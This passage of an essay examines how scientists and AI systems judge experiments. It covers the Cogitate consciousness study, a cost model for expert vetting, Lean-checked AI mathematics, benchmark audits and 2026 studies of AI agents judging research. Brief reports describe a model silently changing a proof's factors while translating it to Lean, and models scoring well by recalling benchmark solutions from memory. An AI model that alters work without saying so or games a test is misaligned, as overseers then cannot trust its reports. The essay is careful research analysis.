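In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree on a test and what each result would mean before anyone knows the result. This makes it harder for the losing side to decide afterwards that the experiment was bad. The Cogitate consortium used this method on two theories of consciousness. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

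According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters locate it mainly towards the back of the brain.

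In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for particular targets. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI, recorded magnetic signals from 102, and used electrodes already inside the brains of 34 people with epilepsy. They tuned their methods on about a third of the scans and magnetic recordings, then ran the final analysis on the rest.

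The table shows the three main predictions and what the researchers found.

| What they tested | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | Predicted it in the prefrontal cortex. They found the type of image there, but little sign of which way it faced. | Predicted it mainly at the back. They found both there, and adding prefrontal data did not help. |
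| How activity changes over time | Predicted a prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. They found the first but generally not the second. | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the image lasts. They found it at 25 of 657 electrodes, but information about direction faded early. |
| How brain areas synchronise | Predicted brief links between the prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise images. The agreed measure did not find them. | Predicted lasting links within the back of the brain. They did not find them. |

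The missing second burst is a serious problem for workspace theory. The same analysis could detect such bursts, since it found the predicted pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, and the prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when images appeared. Franklin recommends this kind of check. The missing links at the back of the brain are weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned.

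Agreeing on a measure in advance did not guarantee that it was a good one. The agreed measure of synchrony is sensitive to noise, so the researchers also tried one based on changes in signal strength. This second measure showed prefrontal links at the time workspace theory predicted, but still no lasting links at the back of the brain. Someone who trusts the second measure will judge workspace theory more favorably, but if they trust it because it gave the expected result, they repeat the regress by using the expectation to validate its own test.

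Ferrante and colleagues said the results challenged central claims of both theories, but declined to give an overall verdict. They let supporters of each theory publish their own interpretations and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They acknowledged that the theorists could change where in the brain they locate consciousness and keep the mathematical core of their theory. The agreed criteria don't settle whether that would be a reasonable revision or an excuse.

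The argument had become bitter before the paper came out. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in 2023, after the first results, when many researchers signed an open letter attacking integrated information theory as unscientific. More recently, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argued that the study's more important lesson is about the limits of the measurements. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

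The collaboration narrowed the dispute. Workspace theorists who had helped design the experiment would find it harder to blame a missing prefrontal burst on bad design. But the two sides had agreed only on how to test certain predictions, and they could still disagree about how much each prediction mattered to its theory.

### Who breaks the regress

The regress doesn't hold up most experiments for long, because scientists can check them against something known. The liver team, for example, could test its tissue with drugs that already worked. When no such check exists, scientists still often agree, but it takes people who understand the instrument. Drever's group knew how a bar with stored energy should respond to five pulses in a row. The LIGO analysts recognised a common glitch in the Louisiana detector. The Cogitate researchers knew that magnetic signals from the back of the brain can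 leak into measurements of the front, so they didn't assume that a faint prefrontal signal came from there.

An outsider could have reached the right answer about Weber by counting laboratories, since about ten had failed to find what he claimed. But a count is useful only if the experiments don't share a fault. OPERA got the same wrong answer twice because it used the same faulty clock. Even the argument that something is real because different microscopes show it depends on knowing enough about how the microscopes work to tell that they are really different.

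## When testing saves expert time and when it does not

Drever's group spent two months feeding weak pulses into its detector to answer one of Weber's objections. A laboratory that runs the same well-understood test on a thousand compounds can spread that kind of work over all of them. Testing can greatly reduce or increase the amount of expert work as well as move it, depending mostly on how many claims share a test.

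### A simple cost model

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an expert needs $h$ hours to judge a claim by reading. Testing instead takes $D$ expert hours to design and vet the test, where vetting means judging, before accepting the result, that the test could have exposed the claim if it were false. The $n$ claims that the test serves share those hours. A fraction $a$ of the results are ambiguous, and an expert needs $i$ hours to resolve each one. The expert time per claim is then

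$$\frac{D}{n}+a\,i$$

If $a\,i$ is less than $h$, testing saves time once

$$n>\frac{D}{h-a\,i}$$

If $h$ is 3 hours, $D$ is 200 hours, $a$ is 0.1 and $i$ is 5 hours, the break-even point is 200/(3 − 0.1 × 5), or 80 claims.

| Claims | Hours to read them all | Hours to test them all | Testing hours per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 200.5 | 200.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 205 | 20.5 |
| 80 | 240 | 240 | 3 |
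| 1,000 | 3,000 | 700 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,200 | 0.52 |

Testing always takes at least half an hour of expert time per claim on average, because one result in ten is ambiguous and takes an expert five hours. Ambiguity can matter more than the time spent designing the test. If the design time $D$ doubles, the break-even point rises to 160 claims. If half the results are ambiguous instead of a tenth, it rises to 400, and if 60 percent are ambiguous, testing never saves time.

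The model assumes that reading and testing are equally reliable. A good test is often more reliable, so a laboratory may be willing to spend 200 hours on a single important claim. The model also assumes that someone can tell which results are ambiguous. The A-Lab's software counted misread patterns as successes, so its results appeared to need almost no expert time.

### From shared tests to one-off experiments

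CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and give entrants only each protein's sequence of building blocks. A computer scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the measured shape. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92, and people could tell from the scores that it had far outdone every earlier entry without having to understand its neural network.

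CASP takes little extra work for what it delivers, partly because laboratories were already going to measure the protein shapes it uses to score predictions. Occasionally, though, a result needs expert interpretation. In 2020, even the best predictions for one protein matched the measured shape poorly. Specialists reexamined the measurements using AlphaFold's model as a guide and arrived at a shape closer to the prediction. The automated scoring was correct, but the measured shape it used as a reference needed revising, and only people who knew the measuring technique could work that out.

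Drug chemists rely on similar shared tests, such as standard assays that measure whether a molecule binds to a protein or blocks an enzyme. These tests can produce false results on a large scale. In 2008 Kerim Babaoglu, Brian Shoichet and colleagues examined all 1,274 apparent blockers of a bacterial enzyme from a screen of 70,563 molecules. They found that 95 percent were sensitive to detergent, a sign that the molecules had clumped together and trapped the enzyme. After more tests on the rest, the team had no specific, reversible blockers left. Adding detergent takes no special skill, but someone first had to discover that clumping was a problem. Every laboratory that runs such a screen can now use that discovery.

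One-off experiments are at the other end of the scale. Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory-software company Benchling, told R&D World that experiments fall into rough thirds. Some are repetitive enough to automate in-house, some make sense to send to a contractor, and some are one-off work that may never repay the cost of automating it. He was talking about the cost of robots, and his company sells software for the first two kinds, but the same reasoning applies to design time. If the liver team altered DNA packaging directly to find out how vorinostat works, it would spend most of the design time on that one claim.

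Counting runs instead of claims overestimates $n$. Merck rebuilt its testing of patient samples from vaccine trials around automated workflows that, according to R&D World, support more than 1.1 million samples, and the company reports a tenfold gain in efficiency. Thousands of those samples may go into a single claim about whether one vaccine works. The automation saves a lot of laboratory labour, but the hours experts spend designing the trial are divided among only a few claims.

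### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean is close to an ideal shared test. The same small core program checks proofs in both geometry and number theory, and its result is almost never ambiguous. Ding and colleagues rank formal checkers first among ways to verify AI research, above running code and physical experiments, with human and model opinion near the bottom.

The saving can be large, because judging a research proof by reading it takes much longer than three hours. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and wrote that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In August 2026 it released ten more results, this time with Lean proofs. The write-up runs to 249 pages, but according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the only step left for a person is to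 read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. In the cost model, $a$ is then 1, since every theorem needs this step, but $i$ may be an hour instead of several days.

That step is necessary because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone writes a theorem about every natural number $n$ for which $n-5$ is negative, meaning the numbers from 0 to 4. Under Lean's rule no such number exists, so Lean would accept a proof that all of them are prime, or that none are. Either proof would be valid but would establish nothing about the numbers from 0 to 4. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject could spot the problem in a minute, but a faster computer or a longer proof would not reveal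 it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof.

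Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument and two papers that built on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Three is a small share of 722, but nobody had had time to read most of the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

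Mathematicians also had to decide which results were worth their time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant and one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even reading the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, was overwhelming. Lean can't help with this because it checks trivial and important theorems in the same way.

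A Lean proof also may not match the paper it comes with. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example in which the written proof reaches a true claim, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$, but wrongly factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without flagging the change. Lean accepted the translation even though the written proof was wrong.

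They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result, a proof announced in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One intermediate step bounds the size of a function $N^{-1}F$ and its first $m$ derivatives by the size of another function, $F$, and its derivatives. The first bound below is from the paper, and the second is from the Lean code:

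$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\qquad\qquad\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The Lean version needs control over one more derivative of $F$, so it is weaker. In another step, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean code, provided the formal statement is right, but those who want to learn the method or use the first bound in other work still have to check the paper.

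Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so people and AI systems may still translate most theorems correctly, but no program can certify every translation.

Reading the Lean code instead of the paper may not be much easier. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 projects from OpenAI's collection and found that 40 percent of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in mathlib, Lean's main library. Many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs apparently serve no purpose.

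Without a formal check, experts are back to spending their time reading the proof. In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework from particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

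### Faults in tests that everyone uses

AI developers test coding and mathematics systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Experts write and check the problems once, and a computer can then score any number of answers. Three audits in 2026 found many more faults in these benchmarks than their users had assumed.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | How they chose it | Faulty problems |
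|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 coding problems | An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 runs | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 coding problems | An automated filter had flagged them | About 30% of all 731 |
| FrontierMath | All 350 mathematics problems | They reviewed the whole set with the help of AI | 42% of the 350 |

In SWE-bench Verified, a system must fix a real software bug, and hidden tests then check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem didn't mention. In one case, a fix failed unless it contained a function named `get_annotation`, though a correct fix could have used any name. Other tests checked for features that the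 problem didn't call for.

The 59.4 percent figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, all of which a system had failed. Systems are more likely to fail problems with broken tests, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Auditing failed problems was a sensible way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it would miss most tests that accept wrong ones, because a system would usually pass those.

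OpenAI also found that systems could score well from memory. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or their published solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 286 flagged problems to be broken, while five engineers per problem judged 249 to be broken. Those counts are 27 and 34 percent of all 731 problems, and both could be too low if the filter missed faulty problems. The engineers more often objected that the tests were too lenient and let an incomplete fix pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even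 worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set alone, estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the problems are unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", so the estimates may not conflict.

FrontierMath consists of math problems that experts wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher hours to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the total, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The review covered every problem, so the 42 percent is a count rather than an estimate from a sample.

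Audits like these add to $D$, but shared tests can still save expert time. Before SWE-bench Verified came out, three experts reviewed each of its 1,699 candidate problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews, and the 2026 audit added at least 828. If each review took an hour, which is a guess, the total would be about 6,000 hours. The 64 runs with o3 alone would have produced 32,000 attempted fixes, so the reviews would come to about 11 minutes per attempted fix even if nobody else had used the benchmark.

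A fault in a shared test does more harm than one reader's misjudgment of a claim. Another reader may well catch the misjudgment, but everyone who uses a faulty test gets the same wrong verdict. Faults also matter more as systems improve. A benchmark that rejects correct answers to a sixth of its problems can still distinguish a system that solves 20 percent from one that solves 50 percent. It is much less useful for comparing systems that score around 80 percent, as the best ones did on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026.

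### Outcomes that speak for themselves

Some outcomes seem to need no expert to judge them, such as whether a plane flies or a patient survives. If an AI system designed a strange-looking aircraft and it flew, nobody would need an aerodynamicist to confirm that it could.

Testing saves expert time when the claim does little more than describe the outcome and nothing else could plausibly have produced that outcome. When doctors first gave insulin to children with severe diabetes in 1922, some who had been close to death recovered quickly. The doctors knew the disease was fatal without treatment, so they did not need a control group to see that insulin worked.

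But people usually want to know more than the outcome shows. Passengers want a plane that will keep flying, and aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of any one system to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. A single plane would take more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers have to rely on analysis and tests of separate parts.

The outcome that matters for patients is often slow or uncommon, so doctors use a surrogate measure, which they can observe sooner and expect to predict the outcome. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them because they believed the drugs saved lives.

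The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo and included only those whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so treatment had worked in all of them by the surrogate measure. The 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that, over an average of ten months of treatment, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

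The usual explanation is that these drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of that damage, just as the DNA-packaging changes may accompany liver scarring without causing it.

Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the harm. A doctor with 30 such patients would on average have seen one die in ten months without the drugs and two or three with them. More than 90 percent of the patients on the drugs survived, and each survivor would have looked like a success.

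CAST also supports the objection in one respect, because its main result was a count of deaths, which takes no knowledge of cardiology to read. The difficult judgment came before the trial began, when somebody had to doubt a measure that most specialists trusted and persuade them to give half the patients a placebo.

A surrogate can be a very good shared test once trials have shown that it predicts the outcome, but it may still not work for a new kind of drug. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent deaths from heart disease. Torcetrapib, which works differently, also lowered LDL and greatly raised the supposedly protective HDL. But in a trial of about 15,000 people that Pfizer stopped in 2006, 93 people on the drug died, compared with 59 in the control group. So somebody has to judge whether each new drug is similar enough to the old ones for the surrogate to apply, and in the cost model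 that judgment limits $n$.

### Whether a statistician could do the vetting

Many faults in tests are similar in every field. A statistician who knows nothing about cardiology can ask whether a heart drug trial assigned patients at random, whether the people judging the results knew who got the drug, and how many analyses the researchers tried. If such methodologists can vet tests, the bottleneck in expert time is less severe, because the same person can vet them in chemistry, medicine and psychology.

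Some of these checks take only arithmetic. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake. Nick Brown and James Heathers applied this check to psychology papers in 2016 without needing to know whether the psychology made sense. About half of the 71 papers they could test reported at least one impossible average.

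A good methodologist might also have questioned the drugs that CAST tested, simply by asking whether anyone had counted deaths. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out formal conditions for a trustworthy surrogate. The central one is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

$$P(\text{death}\mid \text{surrogate},\text{treatment})=P(\text{death}\mid \text{surrogate})$$

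This condition fails if the drug can also kill or save patients by another route. A statistician can state the condition and check it once enough deaths have occurred in a trial. Before then, somebody has to judge whether another route is likely, and a specialist who knows how the drug affects heart muscle can judge that better than the statistician can.

The same limit applies to the arsenic and OPERA experiments. A statistician would have found little wrong with either comparison, because spotting the problems required knowing what could go wrong with those particular materials or instruments.

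Methodologists can still reduce how much specialists have to examine. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI found 138 suspicious problems by counting how often a model failed them, which takes no understanding of the code. Engineers then had to review 138 problems instead of 500, but it took their expertise to see that a test required a function name nobody had mentioned. This kind of screening finds only faults that make the scores look suspicious. If a test had accepted every wrong fix, the model would have scored perfectly on that problem, and nobody would have sent it to the engineers.

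## How well AI systems judge experiments in 2026

The expert who vets a test may not have to be human. If an AI system could choose a decisive test, spot a confound and notice a misread result as well as a specialist can, laboratories could run as many copies of it as they could afford, and the expert bottleneck would mostly disappear. In 2026, several groups measured how close current systems come to this. The results vary widely, partly because in some studies people had decided much more of the test in advance.

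### Choosing the next experiment

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, made the most direct comparison with people. For about six months they ran AI agents on 26 computational research projects in six fields, including robot control, cloth simulation and the tracking of cells in microscope images. Senior researchers reviewed the projects several times a day and corrected agents that were heading in the wrong direction. Sun and colleagues turned 248 of these corrections into a test. A model is given the project's files from just before the correction, along with the agent's original plan and a corrected plan, and must choose the better plan, a task on which guessing would score 50 percent.

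In one project, an AI agent was assembling test questions for a small language model, which had scored 0 out of 480 on three groups of coding problems. The agent proposed switching to a larger model. According to a note in the files, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, but nobody had verified the note. The researcher kept the small model and asked for more suitable questions. A later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, a fault that would also have affected a larger model's score. When the small model's answers were regraded, 70 were correct.

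In another case, the agent was fitting a cloth simulator to recorded motion. It held four of the six parameters at zero, and the best values of the other two kept falling at the edge of the search range. The agent proposed searching that range more finely. The researcher pointed out that nobody had measured the four parameters as zero and asked for a fit of all six. The agent had introduced the restriction to zero itself and repeated it in every run until it looked like a rule. Claude Opus 5 judged this case, called the restriction "human-authorized" and sided with the agent.

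The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the corrected plan. The first two columns use a medium reasoning setting. The third gives each model's best result across seven settings, some with more reasoning and some with a chance to reconsider.

| | With project files | Plans alone | Best with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 58.9 | 46.8 |
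| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1 | 46.8 | 37.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| Average of the five | 39.2 | 55.8 | |
| Researchers new to the projects | 73.4 | | |

The human score comes from 13 doctoral students and postdocs who had never seen the projects. With 248 cases, each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the people were probably better than Astra even at its best, though not hugely better.

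Every model did worse when it could read the files. Sun and colleagues point out that the files contain the original agent's mistaken explanations as well as its data, and a model may accept the explanations along with the data. The files also show which plan continues the project's earlier work. In the cloth case, Opus 5 gave this as a reason for its choice. Every case comes from a moment when a researcher changed course, so continuing is always marked wrong. A score well below 50 percent therefore means the model consistently favored continuing. The test includes no cases where continuing was right, so it can't measure how often a model would wrongly stop a good plan.

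Asking the models to reconsider, without telling them whether they had been right, raised their average from 39.2 to 44.0 percent in the first round. They corrected 422 wrong answers and changed 302 right ones to wrong. In a second round they corrected 264 and changed 305 to wrong, and the average fell to 42.3 percent. In the scorer case, Opus 5 first chose the larger model, then questioned the zeros and switched to the corrected plan. In the next round it switched back, on the assumption that another coding test with normal scores used the same grading code. The code in the project folder showed that it didn't.

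Astra chose the corrected plan in 72 percent of the cases where the deciding issue was a suspicious result, but in only 55 percent of those where the proposed experiment would have answered a different question from the project's.

These scores don't estimate how often models misjudge ordinary research decisions. Sun and colleagues kept almost only cases on which the models' answers had varied, which removed those that every model found easy or hard. They also assumed that the correction was right, and Grok 4.6 wrote each corrected plan with access to the project's later history. In the scorer case, the corrected plan includes repairing the scorer, which the senior researcher had not asked for at the time. The human judges could consult an AI assistant, by default GPT-5.6 Terra, so their 73.4 percent isn't a score for unaided people, although Terra's own score makes it unlikely that their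 correct answers came mostly from the assistant. None of the cases involved laboratory work.

### Approving weak designs

A model can also vet a design before anyone runs it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a proposed machine-learning experiment could test its hypothesis. A model removed the results from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference in the field, leaving the hypothesis and the experimental plan. Of the 1,099 resulting proposals, 641 came from papers whose reviewers had rated the methods as sound and 458 from papers rated poorly.

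Twelve models, the newest from early 2026, judged the proposals. With ordinary instructions, they approved on average 91.8 percent of the strong proposals, but also 74.0 percent of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything not clearly strong, approvals fell to 19.9 percent for weak proposals and 36.2 percent for strong ones. Under this stricter instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. For most models, the instruction changed the approval rate more than it improved their ability to distinguish strong proposals from weak ones.

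The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have marked some down for faults that don't show in the plan. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8 percent of the designs these researchers judged unsound.

The published percentages can also be used to compare these researchers with the models, with the reviewers' ratings as the standard. The model figures are for models given ordinary instructions.

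| | Rejected, of 208 weak proposals | Approved, of 119 strong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 92% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 83% |
| Average of 12 models | 35% | 84% |

The researchers were about as harsh on strong proposals as GPT-5.4 but caught many more of the weak ones. Averaging the two columns gives a modest gap, with 75 percent for the researchers and 69 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models on this measure. But in vetting, approving a weak design is a worse mistake than rejecting a strong one, so a reviewer that approves two thirds of weak designs offers little protection even if it rarely rejects a good one.

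The experimental design does affect how AI models judge a proposal. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 strong proposals with ones that plainly didn't match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent, but the model missed subtler flaws. Access to the literature didn't solve the problem, as one system that had it still approved 66 percent of weak proposals at its strictest setting. These results all come from machine learning, which is probably the science where these models are strongest.

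### Using the results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents use the evidence they have. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mainly require following a procedure correctly. Others, such as working out which ions are in a solution, require the agent to form a hypothesis and choose tests.

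Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each run it analysed, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing and revising a belief. In 68 percent of these runs, the agent obtained a result and continued without using it. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief in response to a contradictory result in only 26 percent, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7 percent.

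The 68 percent figure is less bad than it sounds. Agents ignored evidence most often on the procedural tasks, in 82 percent of runs, but they also performed best on those tasks. Ignoring a result must sometimes have been harmless, such as when a check came out as expected. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. Human chemists ignore results too, and it is hard to say how far behind them the agents are without knowing how often chemists do this on the same tasks.

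AI agents were unreliable at identifying ions and working out molecular structures. The chance that an agent would succeed on all of four to six attempts was below 5 percent. Showing it the first steps of a successful run didn't help on these tasks, and it improved only when it received nearly the whole solution.

Ríos-García and colleagues also compared two scaffolds, the programs that pass instructions and tool results to the model. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, while the model's measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent. If that holds generally, laboratories can expect better judgment to come mostly from better models. But the comparison covered only two scaffolds, and neither divided work among agents that check each other.

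A specialist's judgment draws on both general reasoning and knowledge of the field. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to test the reasoning alone by inventing worlds in which existing knowledge is useless. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, an AI scientist that explores five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. Albert has three to six instruments per world and up to 24 hours. One agent proposes hypotheses and experiments, a second picks one to test, and a third carries it out. They repeat this until the second agent decides that the theory is complete.

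With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal law but only two in chemistry. With either model, it found at most three of the five laws in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds.

These are good results for laws that could not have come from a textbook. But Rowstron and Chadha counted the best of three runs and did not penalise false laws. If Albert reports five true laws and four false ones, it gets full marks, but anyone who wants to use the laws still has to find out which are false. People had also chosen worlds where everything relevant was observable and built instruments that worked, so Albert never had to check for faults such as a loose cable.

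In a second ARIA task, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, with noisy measurements and a charge for each experiment after the first 15. Letting it write its own analysis code helped surprisingly little overall. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35. Which of them judged better depends on the charge per experiment, which ARIA chose.

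### Two projects from start to finish

The tests so far isolate one judgment at a time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, they gave the research question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. People chose the question, the budget and the standard for success, and told the agent to seek AI reviews of its drafts. The agent chose the hypotheses and experiments.

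The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the engineering, which the agents completed almost entirely without help, and they thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents then discarded those hypotheses after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

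Both agents failed to recognize that a negative result is weak evidence against a hypothesis when the experiment is too small to detect a real effect. They could have run larger experiments. Both had spent less than half of their model budget when they finished, and one settled on its approach after 5 hours, although it had planned 42 hours of exploration.

The agents also had access to good criticism. Each sent its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised several of the faults that the human authors considered most serious, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewer never saw a good paper, so it is unknown whether it could recognise one. GPT-5.4's behaviour on SoundnessBench shows that a model can reject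 bad work by rejecting everything.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had only six days to study, so a person given six days might have done badly too. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found the same kinds of failure. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, but premature rejection on thin evidence occurred in all the main runs.

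### Where AI systems judged well

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that in the best-known successes of AI scientists, people still specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success. Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan worked on both this paper and the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, so the two aren't independent. The paper's description of people's role fits some of the favourable evidence much better than the rest.

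It fits poorly with a diamond laboratory in Japan. Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, gave AI agents control of an instrument that measures how defects in diamond respond to microwave pulses. One agent, running on GPT-6, acted as principal investigator. Over about 30 hours it rejected 75 research questions proposed by other agents before selecting a revised one. It then derived a law stating how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the response to every sequence of up to $L$ pulses:

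$$d_L=L^2+1$$

For three pulses, that is ten measurements. To test the law, the agents would make the ten measurements, predict the response to four further sequences, and compare the predictions with the data. But the first design included nine three-pulse measurements arranged in a complete grid, and ordinary interpolation from those nine would also have predicted the four responses. The principal investigator rejected the design because a correct prediction would not have favoured the law over interpolation, the same weakness that made test A a poor choice for vorinostat. The replacement used five three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones, and with these the law and interpolation predicted different results.

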